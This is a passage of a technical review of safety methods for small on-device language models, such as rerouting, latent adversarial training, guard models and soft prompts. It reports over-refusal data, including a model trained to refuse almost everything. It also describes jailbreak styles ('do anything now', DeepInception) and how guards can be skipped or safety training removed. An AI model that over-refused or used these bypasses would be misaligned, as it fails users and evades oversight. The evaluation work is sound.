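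The Mistral figure is also unreliable because Wertheizer and colleagues give 22.1% in their main results but 83.1% beside some examples from what seems to be the same model. Garbling is therefore a real risk of rerouting, and its extent depends heavily on the training details. A developer who uses the method should read a few dozen replies to suspicious-looking prompts before trusting any benchmark.

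### A gain that vanished on retraining

Wertheizer and colleagues found that the public circuit-breaker model from Zou and colleagues scored higher on MT-Bench than the undefended model, 7.20 against 6.44, with Llama-3-8B as the judge. Safety training rarely improves a model's answers that much, so they examined the text.

In 120 of 160 answers, the released model continued past the end of its turn and invented further turns of conversation, and 140 answers ran to the length limit. On one programming question, it wrote the same code as the undefended model, then added several imaginary turns agreeing with itself. The judge gave this answer 9 out of 10 and the undefended model's answer 5. Wertheizer and colleagues trace the fault to a setting in the released files that replaces the end-of-turn token with the end-of-text token. Their retrained model, which kept the normal setting, stopped at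 the end of its turn and scored 6.24.

Zou and colleagues reported no such gain, so the fault mainly affects later comparisons that used the released model with a judge that favours long answers. A 0.7-point bonus for needlessly long answers could easily hide a real loss. Reporting the average answer length next to the judge's score would expose most such cases. MT-Bench scores also can't be compared across studies, since the same undefended Llama-3-8B scores 8.05, 6.89 and 6.42 in three of the papers discussed here.

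### AnchorRep's narrow optimum

Wertheizer and colleagues designed AnchorRep to prevent garbled replies. They train LoRA adapters so that the model's hidden states for harmful prompts no longer form the same pattern as those of another model, and they use up to four additional losses to encourage refusals and preserve normal behaviour. With AnchorRep, five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters produced no garbled replies. MMLU scores fell by 1.5 points on Mistral and by less than half a point on the others. Refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard prompts changed by between −8 and +6 points.

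These good results hold for one carefully chosen setting per model. On Mistral, the chosen weight for the main loss was 0.7. Halving it raised refusals of harmless prompts by 51 points, and doubling it raised them by 49. Removing the loss that preserves the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts raised refusals by 78 points and lowered MT-Bench by more than 5. Every other setting tested on Mistral exceeded at least one of the paper's limits on lost usefulness.

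OR-Bench-Hard was used both to compare settings and to report results, so the chosen setting may look a little better there than it would elsewhere. On FalseReject, a separate test, four of the five models refused about as often as before or less often, while Vicuna-7B's refusal rate rose by 12.8 points.

AnchorRep models often answer harmful requests with fluent replies that contain nothing usable, such as a description of an impossible mind-reading machine. Wertheizer and colleagues count this as a success. If the models answered harmless prompts that look harmful in the same way, neither measure would detect the damage, because the replies would be neither refusals nor gibberish. Yoon and colleagues found something similar in larger safety-trained models, whose answers gave fewer usable steps even when they didn't refuse. So for AnchorRep, too, the evidence supports only the claim that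 there was no large loss on the tests used.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training also works on hidden states, but it teaches the model to refuse in spite of interference. In its usual form, an inner step searches for the small change $\delta$ to the hidden state $h$ that makes a refusal least likely, and an outer step adjusts the model so that it refuses anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x,\, h+\delta)\Big].$$

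A second term trains the model on ordinary text to protect its other abilities. In the targeted version, the inner step searches for the change that makes a specific harmful answer most likely.

The search takes time, so later variants replace it with a change known to suppress refusals. One simple candidate is the average difference $\hat D$ between the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, subtract only part of it:

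$$\hat h = h - \lambda\, M \odot \hat D,$$

where $M$ keeps the dimensions in which the difference varies least between examples and sets the rest to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The model then trains to refuse from $\hat h$. They call the full method LATPC.

The results for Llama-3-8B show that a developer can learn little about this kind of training from exam questions. TriviaQA asks for short factual answers. The last column gives refusals of 130 OR-Bench prompts. ReFAT is an earlier variant that subtracts the whole difference.

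| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | TriviaQA | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 62.6 | 52.4 | 10.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 63.0 | 51.1 | 37.2% |
| Targeted version | 62.2 | 51.6 | 44.6% |
| ReFAT | 62.4 | 52.7 | 29.2% |
| LATPC | 63.1 | 60.0 | 26.2% |

All the MMLU scores are within half a point of the starting score, but refusals of harmless prompts roughly tripled or quadrupled. With 130 prompts, a rise of 27 points is more than five times its standard error. The 3-point gap between ReFAT and LATPC is about four prompts, which is too small to show a real difference.

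Yi and colleagues examined the model's hidden states to find the reason. Before training, the states for harmless prompts that look harmful were close to those for other harmless prompts. After training, they were between those for harmless and harmful prompts, so the model treated these prompts more like dangerous requests.

LATPC tries to correct this while the model is running. A simple classifier at each layer recognises harmless prompts that look suspicious and shifts their hidden states back. In a separate experiment on Llama-3, this cut refusals from 52.3% to 36.2%. The 36.2% should match the 26.2% in the main results, and Yi and colleagues don't explain the difference. If 36.2% is right, LATPC refuses about as often as plain latent adversarial training. On Mistral-7B, training raised refusals from 22.5% to 83.1%, and the correction lowered them to 45.0%. The classifiers were trained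 on OR-Bench prompts, so the correction might work less well on prompts from other sources.

LATPC's gain of nearly 8 points on TriviaQA doesn't show that the training is harmless either. Plain refusal training on mixed data gave almost the same gain, and Yi and colleagues attribute LATPC's gain to the ordinary conversations in the training data. Those conversations could have offset a loss of several points from the adversarial part of the training.

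Robustness training may also reduce mathematical ability. Xie, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score fell from 75.4 to 60.4 after latent adversarial training. The drop is too large to be sampling error, although a change of answer format could explain part of it. Their table of ability scores also seems to contain a copying error in the row for circuit breakers on the same model, so the result needs a second measurement. If that measurement confirms the drop, there may have been a similar loss in Yi and colleagues' study that the steady MMLU score did not reveal.

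### More robustness, more refusals

Xie, Zhang and colleagues developed a variant called DeepRefusal. Its target is the refusal direction, the same one that motivated rank-1 LoRA training. If $\hat r$ is that direction with length 1, they remove it from a hidden state $h$ by

$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top h),$$

which is the same subtraction that gradient projection applies to weight updates. During training, the program removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and the model has to learn to refuse without it. In some examples the model also has to start refusing after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

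The probability $p$ of removal controls the strength of the training, and they tried six values of $p$ on Llama-3-8B with everything else unchanged. The first row below averages the results over six attacks and the unmodified harmful requests.

| Removal probability $p$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 37.0% | 26.3% | 15.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
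| Harmless prompts refused | 20.0% | 22.0% | 23.5% | 28.5% | 40.5% | 49.5% |

This is the clearest evidence here that robustness training causes over-refusal, because only the training strength changes between columns. Raising the strength from 0 to 0.5 removes nearly all the harmful answers and adds 8.5 points of over-refusal. Raising it to 1 adds another 21 points with almost no extra safety, so there is little reason to go beyond 0.5. Each over-refusal rate has a standard error of about 3 points, which makes neighbouring settings hard to tell apart, but the overall trend is clear.

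The ranking of methods varies by model. On the same 200 harmless prompts, the Llama-3 models refused 39.5% after plain refusal training, 28.5% after latent adversarial training and 29.0% after DeepRefusal. Of the four methods tested, DeepRefusal had the lowest refusal rate on Mistral-7B, at 8.5%, and the highest on Gemma-7B, at 30.5%. Xie, Zhang and colleagues give no rate for the original models, so these figures can rank the methods but can't show how much over-refusal any of them added.

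They describe DeepRefusal's capability loss as minimal, which is true of MMLU:

| Model | MMLU: before | MMLU: after | MT-Bench: before | MT-Bench: after plain refusal training | MT-Bench: after DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.8 | 63.6 | 6.89 | 6.27 | 5.94 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.4 | 46.8 | 5.09 | 4.82 | 4.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.0 | 58.1 | 6.55 | 5.33 | 5.65 |
| Gemma-7B | 50.2 | 50.9 | 5.40 | 4.47 | 4.63 |

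MMLU moved by less than a point on every model, rising as often as it fell. MT-Bench scores, which measure instruction following, fell on all four models, by 0.4 to 1.0 points. Mistral lost 0.9 points, more than half the gap that made the adversarially trained model look bad in Zou and colleagues' table. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern after ordinary SFT on safety examples.

Plain refusal training on the same data lowered MT-Bench scores about as much, so the robustness part of DeepRefusal probably did not cause most of the drop. The more likely cause is the shared fine-tuning data, which included 4,000 ordinary conversations written by other models. A developer could test this with little compute by training on those conversations alone.

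### Reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters

Reasoning models are a harder test, because a small disturbance early in a long solution can spoil the final answer. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) applied circuit breakers to four reasoning models and compared the results with those of their own method, SafeReAct.

SafeReAct is based on the idea that training for long reasoning hides a model's safety behaviour without erasing it. The paper tested this by pruning the weights that matter most for reasoning, except those that also matter for safety, and the pruned models gave fewer harmful answers. SafeReAct then trains LoRA adapters on the full model so that its hidden states for harmful prompts match those of the pruned model. A retain loss on reasoning examples protects the full model's abilities, and the balance between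 the two losses changes during training exactly as in circuit breakers.

Each cell shows the share of harmful requests in JailbreakBench that the model answered, before and after training, followed by the changes in points on GSM8K and MATH500.

| Model | Circuit breakers | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B (Llama) | 33% → 2%; −3, −2 | 33% → 0%; −1, −1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B (Qwen) | 45% → 47%; 0, −1 | 45% → 1%; −1, −2 |
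| OpenThinker-7B (Qwen) | 43% → 41%; −8, −5 | 43% → 0%; −2, −2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B (Qwen) | 23% → 17%; −8, −3 | 23% → 0%; 0, −1 |

Circuit breakers worked well only on the Llama model. On OpenThinker-7B, the training lowered the GSM8K score by 8 points and barely improved safety. That drop is far larger than the sampling error, so the original finding of no detectable maths loss on Llama-3-8B doesn't carry over to these models. Li, Si and colleagues suspect that the harmful examples in the training data were too unlike what the Qwen models write. They also ran circuit breakers with SafeReAct's layers and training settings, and a search for better settings might have improved both the safety and maths results.

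The SafeReAct paper says that its method does not compromise reasoning. Each result alone is consistent with this, because a drop of 1 or 2 points on the 500 problems of MATH500 is within the noise. But seven of the eight scores fell, one stayed level and none rose. If the true change were zero everywhere and the results were independent, the chance of seven falls in seven changes would be 1 in 128. Both tests were run on each trained model, so the results are not independent and the real odds are less extreme, but a loss of about 1 point is still more believable than none. In a further experiment, a medical Llama model lost 3 points on a test of medical questions. These losses are too small for a single test to detect, and for most purposes losing a point in mathematics would be acceptable for this much safety.

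SafeReAct also seems to cause little over-refusal. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2 or 3% to 3 or 4%. Li, Si and colleagues counted refusals by searching for refusal phrases, which would miss garbled replies. SafeReAct should be less likely than circuit breakers to garble replies, because it steers hidden states towards those of a working model, but a garble detector would be easy to add.

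Among the methods in this section, SafeReAct has the best published balance of safety and ability on reasoning models, and AnchorRep has the best on ordinary chat models. Both results come from the groups that invented the methods. All experiments on these methods used models with at least 7 billion parameters, so a developer would have to test whether they work on a 1B or 3B phone model.

### Filtering the pretraining data

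With filtering, developers remove documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so the model never learns what they contain. This avoids interfering with hidden states, and no later training step has to separate harmful knowledge from the harmless knowledge around it. Rerouting and adversarial training make errors in that separation.

Tice and colleagues tried a version of this by filtering out text about AI, which cut misaligned choices by about a third. Robustness training reduces harmful answers by much more, though harmful answers and misaligned choices are different behaviours.

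A model trained on filtered data is supposed to know less about the filtered subject, so a claim of no capability loss can only concern other subjects. Closely related subjects are most at risk, since a filter for dangerous biology will also remove some ordinary virology. If the score on one of MMLU's 57 subjects fell by 20 points, the average over subjects would fall by only about a third of a point, so a developer would need a separate test with a few hundred virology questions to detect the loss.

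A fair comparison also needs a second model pretrained on the unfiltered data, which doubles the cost of pretraining. Most teams can't afford to repeat both runs with several seeds, so they can't separate the effect of the filter from ordinary variation between pretraining runs.

Only teams that train their own base model can use filtering or add synthetic documents. Teams that filter will still have to teach the model to refuse, because filtering doesn't stop it from fulfilling requests that need no special knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter, or from using dangerous text that a user pastes into the prompt.

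## Using a separate guard model instead of more safety training

The methods so far change the small model's weights or start from a specially trained base model. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks prompts, answers or both. The app withholds anything the guard flags. The small model's weights stay the same, so its maths and knowledge can't get worse, and a guard appears to avoid the safety tax altogether.

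In practice, a separate guard model replaces much of the capability loss from further safety training with other drawbacks. It takes up memory that could have held a larger model, delays answers and blocks some harmless requests.

### From prompt to answer

Suppose a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The prompt check classifies the question, and if the question passes, the small model writes an answer. The answer check then classifies the question and answer together, and the app shows the answer only if it passes this check too. If either check raises a false alarm, the parent gets a refusal.

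In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built a longer version of this pipeline around Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Its prompt check first compares the request with a list of harmless patterns and lets any match straight through. Any other request goes to a set of rules for known harmful wordings and to Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that looks for jailbreaks. If either flags the request, the app stops and the 4-billion-parameter model never runs. The list of harmless patterns has to be narrow, because a harmful request that matches one skips the rest of the prompt check.

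Next, the system works out what the user wants and looks for relevant documents. If a message suggests a risk of self-harm, the system can add an instruction to the model's prompt so that the user gets a suitable reply instead of a refusal. After the model answers, the answer check screens the response for harmful content. It also has the model write several more versions, checks whether they are consistent, and compares the answer with any documents the system found. If the answer fails, the app replaces it with a safe alternative.

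Zhou and colleagues removed the checks in turn and sent each version of the system 400 harmful requests from HarmBench:

| Configuration | Attack success rate | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 0.25% | 0.3 s |
| No answer check | 0.25% | 0.3 s |
| No prompt check | 6.75% | 4.0 s |
| Neither check | 16.5% | 2.4 s |
| Model alone | 15.75% | 2.5 s |

The prompt check provided nearly all of the protection on HarmBench, so a developer with room for only one check might start with that one. But most of the benchmark's requests are obviously harmful, and an answer check matters more when a harmless-looking question draws a harmful answer.

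The 0.3 seconds understates the delay for harmless requests, because they have to go through the whole pipeline, while most harmful ones stop at the prompt check. The 4-second row is probably closer to the delay an ordinary user would see with a long answer. A short question about the capital of France took 0.9 seconds. None of these timings comes from a phone, where generating several extra answers to every question would be very slow.

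A developer may want to log rejections for a while without enforcing them, to see how many are false alarms. However, in a separate experiment with 200 harmful prompts, the share that got through rose from 18.5% to 46.0% when the system only logged its prompt rejections.

### Guards small enough for a phone

Meta built Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 for phones by shrinking the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 2.8 GB to 0.44 GB (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, 2024). Meta removed 4 of the model's 16 layers, narrowed the others and stored the weights in 4 bits. It also cut the output layer from about 128,000 possible tokens to 20, since a guard only needs to write "safe" or "unsafe" and the number of a harm category. Distillation from an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard then recovered some of the lost quality.

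Guard developers often report an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) with the detection rate $R$ (the share of harmful items that the guard flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags. These are Meta's results on its own test data:

| Guard | Size | English F1 | False alarms: English | French | German | Vietnamese |
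|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.9 GB | 0.939 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 2.8 GB | 0.899 | 9.0% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 0.44 GB | 0.904 | 8.4% | 7.2% | 13.5% | 13.0% |

In English, the compressed guard is as good as the ordinary 1B version, but both raise about twice as many false alarms as the 8B version. Compression raised the false-alarm rate in six of the eight other languages tested and lowered it in none, so testing only in English would have missed the harm.

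The 1B guard was also oversensitive in an independent test. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used 600 harmless prompts, many of which looked harmful. Llama Guard 3 1B flagged 11.5% of the 600 prompts, and the 8B version flagged 4.8%.

They also trained much smaller guards to copy the 8B model's verdicts on about 75,000 prompts. The test below used 5,761 harmful prompts and the same 600 harmless ones. The delays are medians measured on a desktop processor.

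| Guard | Parameters | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | Not measured |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained as a guard | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT, trained as a guard | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |

The half-billion-parameter guard performs nearly as well as its teacher. Its false-alarm rate is lower by only six prompts out of 600, which may not be a real improvement. Its speed was measured on an 8-bit version and its accuracy on the full-precision version, which was somewhat better at naming the type of harm. DistilBERT is five times as fast but raises more than twice as many false alarms. All three guards missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts, so none is enough protection on its own for a model that answers everything.

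The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that labels items as safe, unsafe or controversial. It comes in three sizes, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters. An app can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The smallest version has an average F1 of 88.1 on seven sets of English prompts, compared with 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 8B. But the 88.1 uses whichever mode scored better on each set, and a developer has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels. The average is 84.7 in strict mode and within a tenth of a point of that in loose mode. This is still higher than Llama Guard's score, but lower than the scores of two 7-billion-parameter guards that 88.1 would have exceeded.

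Which mode scores higher depends on the test set, because the sets follow different policies. Strict mode scores higher on the Aegis prompts (90.8 versus 76.9), while loose mode scores higher on OpenAI's moderation set (77.6 versus 66.5). The report gives no overall false-alarm rate. Two of the seven sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on them.

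LiteLMGuard is far smaller, with 15 million parameters, and its developers did time it on three Android phones, where it took about 135 milliseconds on average. Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025), in *LiteLMGuard*, trained it to decide whether a small model should answer a given prompt, and nothing checks the answer afterward. On the researchers' own test data, it misjudged fewer than 3% of harmful prompts and fewer than 3% of harmless ones. The percentages are consistent with 11 mistakes on 488 prompts, which is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. For example, seven mistakes on 240 prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 1.4% to 5.9%.

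Nakka and colleagues then put LiteLMGuard in front of seven small models, including versions of Gemma, Phi and Llama 3.2. Without it, three of the models had answered more than 80% of plainly harmful requests. The guard cut unsafe answers by at least 87% on average, and it stopped every request written in the style of DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides the request in nested fictional scenes. But the guard could have done this by blocking every prompt that uses the template, and this part of the study can't rule that out because all its prompts were harmful. A fair test would include harmless stories in the same style.

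The published results for Google's ShieldGemma are hard to reconcile. Nakka and colleagues found it the most accurate guard they tested, ahead of LiteLMGuard. The Qwen Team measured an F1 of 60.6 for the 9-billion-parameter version on HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, so it detected about 43% of them. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that ShieldGemma 2B detected only 3.5% of violations of IBM's human resources rules. IBM's own Granite Guardian detected 88.6% with 3 billion parameters and 82.9% with 5 billion, although roughly a quarter of the 3B model's flags were wrong, compared with fewer than a tenth of the 5B model's. IBM's guard may have an advantage on IBM's rules, and ShieldGemma may follow a narrower policy. Developers can't expect a guard's detection rate in one of these tests to hold in a different app.

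Newer guards don't always suit phones better. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) cites an 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 4.1, whose weights would take 4 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. A more promising design for small devices attaches a guard to the main model and reuses that model's internal representations, so the guard doesn't have to process the text from scratch. *PGuard* (2026) reports that such a guard added only 0.03 to 0.41 GiB of weights per graphics card. But its tests used models of 8 to 122 billion parameters on servers, and each model needed its own trained guard.

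### The memory and delay on a phone

At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model takes 1.5 GB of memory. A 1-billion-parameter guard adds 0.5 GB, which increases the total by a third to 2.0 GB. With Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 as the guard, the total would be 1.94 GB. Both models also need memory for a cache of the text they are processing.

The guard takes up half a gigabyte, a small share of memory on a phone with 8 GB. But the 2.0 GB needed for a 3-billion-parameter model and its guard is also enough for a 4-billion-parameter model with no guard. If the app has a fixed memory limit, the fair comparison is between a guarded 3B model and a safety-trained 4B model, which could lose some ability in training and still be more capable. None of the guard studies here makes that comparison. A developer can avoid keeping both models in memory by loading the guard only when needed,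 but this adds a loading delay to each request.

The delay a guard model adds depends on whether it checks the prompt, the answer, or both. On a Motorola Razr phone, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token. Its verdict is only a few tokens long, so most of the delay comes from processing the text it checks. Checking both the prompt and the answer could add up to about 5 seconds.

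Checking a finished answer also makes the user wait longer to start reading. At ten tokens a second, a 100-token answer takes 10 seconds to write, and without a guard the user can read it as it appears. If the guard has to approve the whole answer, the user sees nothing until both the writing and the check are done.

Streaming guards solve part of this problem by checking each token as the model writes it. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard raises an alarm only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, so one odd token doesn't stop an answer. After an alarm, the app can stop the answer, or go back to an earlier point and let the model try again. The 0.6B streaming version has an average F1 of 79.2 on English answers, about 3 points below the version that reads the whole answer. In tests on 813 answers, about 86% of the time the first token the streaming guard flagged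 was in the sentence where people had marked the first problem. For answers with written reasoning, it detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about two thirds of cases. Users may therefore see some harmful text before the app removes it.

Checking text as it streams also slows the phone down, because the processor has to fetch the guard's weights as well as the model's. Running a 4-bit 0.6B guard after every token would add 0.3 GB of memory reads per token to the 3B model's 1.5 GB, a 20% increase. Checking every 20 or 30 tokens would reduce the extra reads but let more text through before the guard could flag it.

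### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

A false-alarm rate of 2% sounds low. Suppose an app receives 10,000 requests and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. There are then 10 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, and the guard wrongly blocks

$$9{,}990 \times 0.02 \approx 200$$

of the harmless ones. Even if it catches all 10 harmful requests, only about 1 in 21 of its blocks is correct. Somebody who sends 20 harmless requests a day would get a mistaken refusal every two or three days.

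In general, if $h$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{dh}{dh + f(1-h)}.$$

This formula shows why guards can look precise in published tests where most prompts are harmful. In the study by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, more than 99% of the prompts that Llama Guard 3 8B flagged were harmful, but so were about 90% of all prompts in the test. If only 1 request in 1,000 were harmful and the guard's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 1.5% of the requests it blocked would be harmful.

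A second check adds false alarms. If the prompt check and the answer check each have a 2% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, together they block about 396 of the 9,990 harmless requests. If both wrongly block the same requests, the total stays at about 200. The true figure would probably lie in between, since the same suspicious wording can trigger both checks.

Most of the published rates are well above 2%. At the 8.4% rate Meta reports for its compressed guard in English, the app would block about 840 harmless requests. In one test, SAFESHIELD blocked 10.5% of 200 harmless prompts, compared with 1.5% refused by the unguarded Qwen model, but it raised the share of harmful prompts stopped from 69% to 88%. Real rates should be lower, because everyday requests to set a timer or summarise an email are much less likely to look dangerous than the prompts in these tests. Finding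 the app's actual rate requires running the guard on a sample of its own traffic, with users' consent.

A developer can also reduce the effect of each mistake. If the guard flags a request with only moderate confidence, the app could instruct the small model to answer carefully instead of refusing the request. The parent who asked about cleaning products would still get an answer, perhaps with an extra warning.

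### Copying a guard into soft prompts

A guard that needs half a gigabyte is less attractive if the main model can learn to imitate it. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the main model to do this with soft prompts. A soft prompt is a list of learned vectors that the app places before the user's text. The vectors have the same format as those for ordinary tokens but don't correspond to any words. The model's own weights don't change.

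Qualcomm researchers used a soft prompt of 100 vectors. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, each vector has 2,048 numbers, so the prompt has 204,800 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 0.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the size of Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4.

To train the vectors, the model first answers a prompt without them. Llama Guard 3 1B then estimates the probability $a$ that its answer $y$ is safe. Training adjusts the vectors to maximise

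$$a\,\min\!\left(0,\ \ln\frac{q(y)}{a}\right) + (1-a)\,\min\!\left(0,\ \ln\frac{q(y_{\text{refusal}})}{1-a}\right),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model with the soft prompt gives to an answer, and $y_{\text{refusal}}$ is a fixed refusal. If the guard considers the answer safe, the first term dominates and the model learns to keep it. If not, the second term teaches it to refuse. Suppose the guard gives an answer a 5% chance of being safe, and the model would refuse with a probability of 10%. The second term is then $0.95\ln(0.10/0.95)$, or −2.1. It rises to zero when the refusal probability reaches 95%, and pushing it higher brings no further gain from that term.

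This objective comes from the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the distance between the guarded system and the soft-prompt model is 0.05, their shares of unsafe answers can differ by at most 5 percentage points. Alfarra and colleagues also trained a version that minimises KL divergence, which gives a looser guarantee.

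The experiments used 10,000 training prompts from BeaverTails and tested four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, all at 4 bits. On HarmBench, Llama Guard 3 8B classified 71% of the 1B Llama's answers as safe without a guard model and 99% with one. Soft prompts closed part of this gap, improving safety by about 20% on the 2B Gemma and the 3B Llama. They also helped against a well-known jailbreak that tells the model it can "do anything now", raising the 3B Llama's share of safe answers from 37% to 77%.

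The comparison with other small add-ons used the 1B and 3B Llama models and seven learning rates. Soft prompts were safer than LoRA at every rate, sometimes by more than 20 points. A steering vector, which shifts the model's hidden state in one layer by a fixed amount, helped the 1B model slightly but made the 3B model less safe.

Soft prompts may not always beat LoRA. The LoRA adapters had a rank of only 2 or 3, to match the soft prompts in number of trainable values, and the lowest learning rate was 6 × 10⁻⁴. The LoRA studies described earlier used 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, so a lower rate might have suited LoRA better. The steering vector had fewer trainable values than either, since it is a single vector and the soft prompt has 100.

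The phone tests measured ability. Alfarra and colleagues ran the 3B Llama on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip, and separately counted refusals of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts labelled safe:

| Llama 3B | IFEval, on phone | GSM8K, on phone | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58.4 | 52.2 | 27.3% |
| With a guard model | Not reported | Not reported | 35.9% |
| Soft prompts, total variation | 53.5 | 49.6 | 36.1% |
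| Soft prompts, KL | 57.0 | 45.0 | 84.6% |

The total variation version refuses about as often as the guarded system it copies, so it seems to have learned the guard's false alarms along with its correct ones. It also loses about 5 points on IFEval and 3 on GSM8K. These losses are close to the limits of what the tests can detect, but a real guard wouldn't change the answers it approves. The KL version refuses 85% of the safe prompts but scores almost as well as the original model on IFEval, so a developer who looked only at IFEval would have chosen it.

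The model alone refuses 27% of these prompts, which suggests that many of them aren't clearly harmless. The increases are therefore more informative than the rates.

The size of the safety gain depends on the judge. The guard used in training and the main judge are both Llama Guards. When Granite Guardian 8B judged the HarmBench answers, soft prompts raised the share of safe answers from 92.3% to 98.3% for the 1B model and from 95.8% to 98.5% for the 3B model. Without soft prompts, Granite Guardian rated far fewer answers unsafe than the main judge did.

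By Alfarra and colleagues' count, a 1B guard adds 114% to the operations per token of the 1B Llama and 39% to those of the 3B Llama, while soft prompts add about 9% to either. Their description of a guarded system as needing about twice the computation of the model alone therefore fits only the smallest model. Alfarra and colleagues give no phone timings for the guard or the soft prompts, and operation counts are a poor guide to delay because a guard can process many tokens at once, while the main model has to generate them one by one.

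### Choosing a guard, safety training or both

Guards are easiest to justify when the developer controls the app and the small model needs all the ability it has. The developer can update the guard without retesting the model's maths or writing, and one guard can serve several models. A very small guard is also quick to retrain. Fine-tuning each candidate for LiteLMGuard took 5 to 30 minutes on one graphics card. Because it is separate, the guard can also protect users from a main model that someone has tampered with, which was one reason Nakka and colleagues built LiteLMGuard.

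A guard can miss harm that depends on context. LiteLMGuard checks only the prompt, so it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent question. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained their half-billion-parameter guard on texts of at most 128 tokens, much shorter than many conversations. Fedorov and colleagues warn that their guard may lack the current knowledge to recognise defamation or false claims about elections, and that prompts could manipulate it.

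A developer who releases a small model's weights can't rely on a guard model alone, because anyone who downloads the small model can run it without the guard, which takes no skill. People can also remove safety training, as Saha and colleagues did with about 15,600 harmful examples, but this takes data, some computing time and intent.

Combining a guard model with safety training makes sense when strangers will use the model and the device has memory to spare. In the SAFESHIELD tests, the Qwen model refused many harmful requests without a guard, and the guard caught most of the rest. Adding a guard may allow gentler safety training, because the model no longer has to stop every attack. The benefit depends on the model and the guard failing on different requests. If the model answers 16% of harmful requests and the guard misses 25%, about 4% get through when their failures are independent,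 but up to 16% get through when the guard misses every request that the model answers.

Developers can also use the guard during training and leave it off the phone. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning with the 4B Qwen3Guard as the source of the reward. One version was rewarded only for safe answers. The other also had a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing. These are the results without written reasoning, on prompts from WildJailbreak and two ability tests:

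| Qwen3-4B | Safe answers | Refusals | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 12.9% | 41.7 | 19.1 |
| Reward for safety only | 100.0% | 96.6% | 42.0 | 19.5 |
| Reward for safety and helpfulness | 98.1% | 5.3% | 40.8 | 18.2 |

With the safety reward alone, the model learned to refuse almost everything, and its science and maths scores didn't change. Adding the helpfulness reward fixed the refusals, and WildGuard, the guard model that scored the answers, rated them nearly as safe as before. A larger Qwen model acting as judge rated only 86.5% of them safe. The model's GPQA score with written-out reasoning fell from 55.9 to 51.2, so this training may itself reduce capability. The phone needs no memory for a guard, but the developer has to measure the model's abilities again after every update.

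## Compressing a model after safety training

Unlike adding a guard model, compression changes almost all of the main model's weights. It usually comes after safety training, so the model on the phone differs slightly from the one its developer aligned. Some researchers find that 4-bit copies answer harmful requests more often than the originals, others find little change, and at least one model refused more after compression.

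### What rounding does to a weight

A 4-bit weight can take one of sixteen values. A common method splits the weights into small groups and spaces the sixteen values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group. In a group with the weights −0.30, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.60, the sixteen values are 0.06 apart, so 0.10 becomes 0.12, 0.04 becomes 0.06, and −0.30 and 0.60 don't change. At 2 bits, the only values are −0.30, 0, 0.30 and 0.60, so 0.10 and 0.04 both become 0.

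One large weight makes the rounding coarser for the other weights in its group. If the 0.60 were 6.00, the 4-bit values would be 0.42 apart and both middle weights would round to 0.12. Smaller groups confine this effect to fewer weights but require storing more scale factors.

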